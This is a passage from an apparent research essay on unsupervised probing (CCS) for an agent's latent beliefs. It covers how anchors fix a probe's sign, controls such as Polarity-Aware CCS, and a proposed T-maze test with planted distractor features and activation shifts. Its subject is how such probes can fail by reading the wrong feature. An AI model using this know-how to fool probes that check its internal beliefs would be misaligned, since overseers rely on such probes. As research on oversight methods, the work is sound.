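A linear probe usually needs fewer anchors. In the earlier example of ten pairs whose differences span three dimensions, it can produce 92 labellings. Each yes-no anchor can at best halve the number of labellings that remain, so seven anchors might be enough. If an unsupervised method has already narrowed the search to eight directions, each with two possible signs, four well-chosen anchors could be enough.

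Anchors help to choose between features only when the features disagree about them. If the winner has more material in 90% of finished chess games, there is a 35% chance that ten random finished games include none that separates "White has won" from "White has more material". The researcher should therefore look for games in which the side with less material won.

Anchors may also differ from the states that matter. When the T-maze agent can see the reward, its activations may encode "visible on the left" in a different direction from "remembered on the left". A probe that reads only the "visible" direction could fit every anchor and still fail in the corridor.

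The reward doesn't move, so the researcher can avoid this by also using the last observation to label the activations recorded in the corridor, but those are then ordinary labels.

### Whether easy anchors help with hard states

A method that uses anchors is no longer unsupervised, even if it is called "nearly unsupervised". If the operator has labels, an ordinary probe might use them better.

The usual reply is that the anchors can come from easy states and the unlabelled pairs from hard ones, as in the combined methods that *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes. For a chess program, the anchors could come from positions with a checkmate in one move, and the pairs from positions that no human can evaluate.

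There is some evidence from language models that a feature found on easy data also works on other data. Burns and colleagues trained CCS probes on Amazon reviews, and across datasets these probes were 0.6 percentage points more accurate than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They speculate that models distinguish right from wrong answers especially clearly on easy tasks.

But this doesn't show that the consistency constraint is what helps. Labelled probes did better than CCS in the same kind of transfer with the quirky models, and Canavan and colleagues' combined methods helped only in some cases. We can't infer from either result what would happen with only a handful of anchors, where the constraint is most likely to help.

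Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, and anchors don't solve this problem. For example, we can see who won a finished game, but not who the network expected to win ten moves earlier.

So the reply is plausible but untested for agents. To support it, a method that combines anchors with a consistency constraint would have to beat a labelled probe trained on the same anchors.

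### Controls from work on text

Farquhar and colleagues offer their experiments partly as sanity checks for future methods. The main lesson for an agent is to plant features that compete with the target and to score the probe against those too. If the probe has low accuracy on the target, high accuracy on a planted feature shows what it found instead.

A different control tests whether a probe responds to the meaning of a change or just to the fact that something changed. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to pairs of safe and harmful statements, such as a stereotype and its negation. They attached "Yes" and "No" to each statement, giving four inputs. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $c$ and $d$ its outputs for the harmful one. Their method,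 Polarity-Aware CCS, calculates two measures:

$$\text{Polar Consistency} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-d)^2 + (b-c)^2\right]\operatorname{sign}(a-c)\operatorname{sign}(d-b)$$

$$\text{Contradiction Index} = ac + bd$$

Accepting a safe statement should be like rejecting its harmful opposite, so a good probe has a Polar Consistency slightly above zero. The Contradiction Index is high if the probe accepts or rejects both statements. The first two rows below are examples from the paper, and the third is added for comparison.

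| Probe | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two probes have opposite signs but nearly the same scores, so these measures don't fix the sign. They don't resolve the arbitrary-feature objection either. If the "Yes" and "No" outputs for each statement add up to 1, replacing each of the four outputs p for any one item with 1 − p leaves both measures unchanged.

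As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the form of the sentence but removes the negation. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed Polar Consistency by 0.274 on average and the Contradiction Index by 0.322. Switching between direct negations and a dataset that also included rephrased opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes therefore seem to respond to negation rather than to an extra word.

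This analysis covers only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting those layers requires labels. The control also can't show that the probe detects truth rather than harmfulness, because adding "not" to a stereotype changes both.

### A proposed test in the T-maze

Nobody seems to have run the test proposed here. It uses an agent with memory and the T-maze from the previous section, with its panel and warning light. While the agent is between the panel and the junction, the researcher probes for its belief about which side the reward is on.

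The maze also contains planted distractors. A second lamp, of a different colour, shows which side of the corridor has a puddle further along. The agent gets a small penalty for stepping in the puddle, so it has a reason to remember which side the puddle is on. The floor is red or blue at random.

| Feature | Does mirroring reverse it? | Closest equivalent in Farquhar and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
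| Reward's side (the target) | Yes | Sentiment of the review |
| First lamp's side | Yes | None |
| Puddle's side | Yes | Alice's stated opinion |
| Floor colour | No | "Banana" or "Shed" |

The simulator chooses the first lamp's side, the panel's signal, the puddle's side and the floor colour independently, with equal probability for each option. A probe that reads only one of the three sides will score about 50% on the other two. As before, the floor colour can mislead a probe only in combination with a side, so the researcher should also score the probe separately on each floor colour.

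A third lamp, which lights up on a random side and predicts nothing, corresponds to "ttt". Moving only this lamp should not change the probe's output.

The researcher records episodes, mirrors the recordings and runs both versions through the trained network. The simulator saves the true value of every feature in a separate file, which the researcher opens only for scoring. The researcher fixes the sign using a few separate episodes with known answers.

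Several comparisons are needed to interpret the score:

- **CCS from 50 random starting points**, as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, shows whether the result depends on the starting weights.
- **PCA on the paired differences** shows whether the CCS loss adds anything to the contrast pairs. Since both methods may find the same feature, the researcher should also count how often they agree. Two independent methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of episodes.
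- **Random probes** set the floor, which may be well above 50%. If the pairs are so clean that their differences all lie along one line, every random probe will score 100% once its sign is fixed.
- **A labelled probe** sets the ceiling. If it fails, the agent may not represent the reward's side in a linear form, and the test says little about CCS.
- **Labelled probes on the current view and on an untrained copy of the network** check for other sources of the answer. The first should score 50%, since nothing in view at that point should reveal the reward's side. The second shows how much of the ceiling is due to what the agent learned.

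The researcher should choose the loss settings before looking at the scores. In the Pong experiment by Dumas and colleagues, changing the weight of the term that rules out constant probes made little difference to the superficial features their probe found.

### Shifting the feature and predicting the turn

To test whether the agent uses the feature that the probe reads, the researcher changes the activations $h$ so that the probe's output $p$ becomes $1-p$:

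$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{\theta^{\mathsf T}\tilde h + b}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta$$

Here $\tilde h$ is $h$ minus the mean, and $\theta$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. The researcher makes this change in episodes where the probe reads "right", so that it reads "left" instead. The predictions from the panel and the warning light then differ between features.

| What the direction represents | Panel "same side", light off | Panel "opposite side", light off | Panel "same side", light on |
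|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the reward is on the left | Left | Left | Right |
| Memory of a lamp on the left, still in use | Left | Right | Right |
| A tendency to turn left | Left | Left | Left |
| Puddle on the left | No change | No change | No change |

The prediction in the last row is about the turn. Shifting the representation of the puddle should instead change which side of the corridor the agent walks on.

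The researcher should repeat the test with many random vectors of the same size. A shift that only destroys the agent's memory could still produce the predicted turn half the time, so a shift along the probe's direction has to produce it clearly more often than that. If the shift has no effect, the agent may have stored a second copy of the information elsewhere or restored the information at the next step. Bush and colleagues repeated part of their intervention at every step, and the researcher could do the same in the T-maze test.

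### Results for and against

In the best result for CCS, most of the 50 probes would score close to the ceiling on the reward's side, well above PCA and random probes, but near 50% on the first lamp and the puddle. Shifting the feature would also produce the turns in the first row of the table. If PCA did equally well, the result would support using contrast pairs, but not the CCS loss in particular.

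It would count against the method if the labelled probe succeeded but many CCS probes read the puddle or the first lamp. Results that changed with the starting weights would also count against it, because an operator without labels couldn't tell which run to trust.

Theory gives no reason to expect CCS to find the reward rather than the puddle, so a single success might depend on the penalties in that particular maze. The researcher could retrain the agent with increasingly large puddle penalties. If CCS switched to the puddle while the labelled probe could still read the reward's side, this would be strong evidence that salience determines which feature CCS finds. If CCS kept finding the reward even when the puddle accounted for more of the variation within pairs, this would count against the salience explanation.

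A separate comparison would test whether combining anchors with an unsupervised method saves labels. The researcher could take five anchors from mazes with short corridors and use them to choose among the directions that the method finds in long corridors, where the agent has to remember more. The researcher would also train a labelled probe on the same five anchors. If the chosen direction were more accurate than the probe in new long corridors, the unlabelled pairs would have reduced the need for labels. If the two were equally accurate, the operator might as well use the labelled probe.
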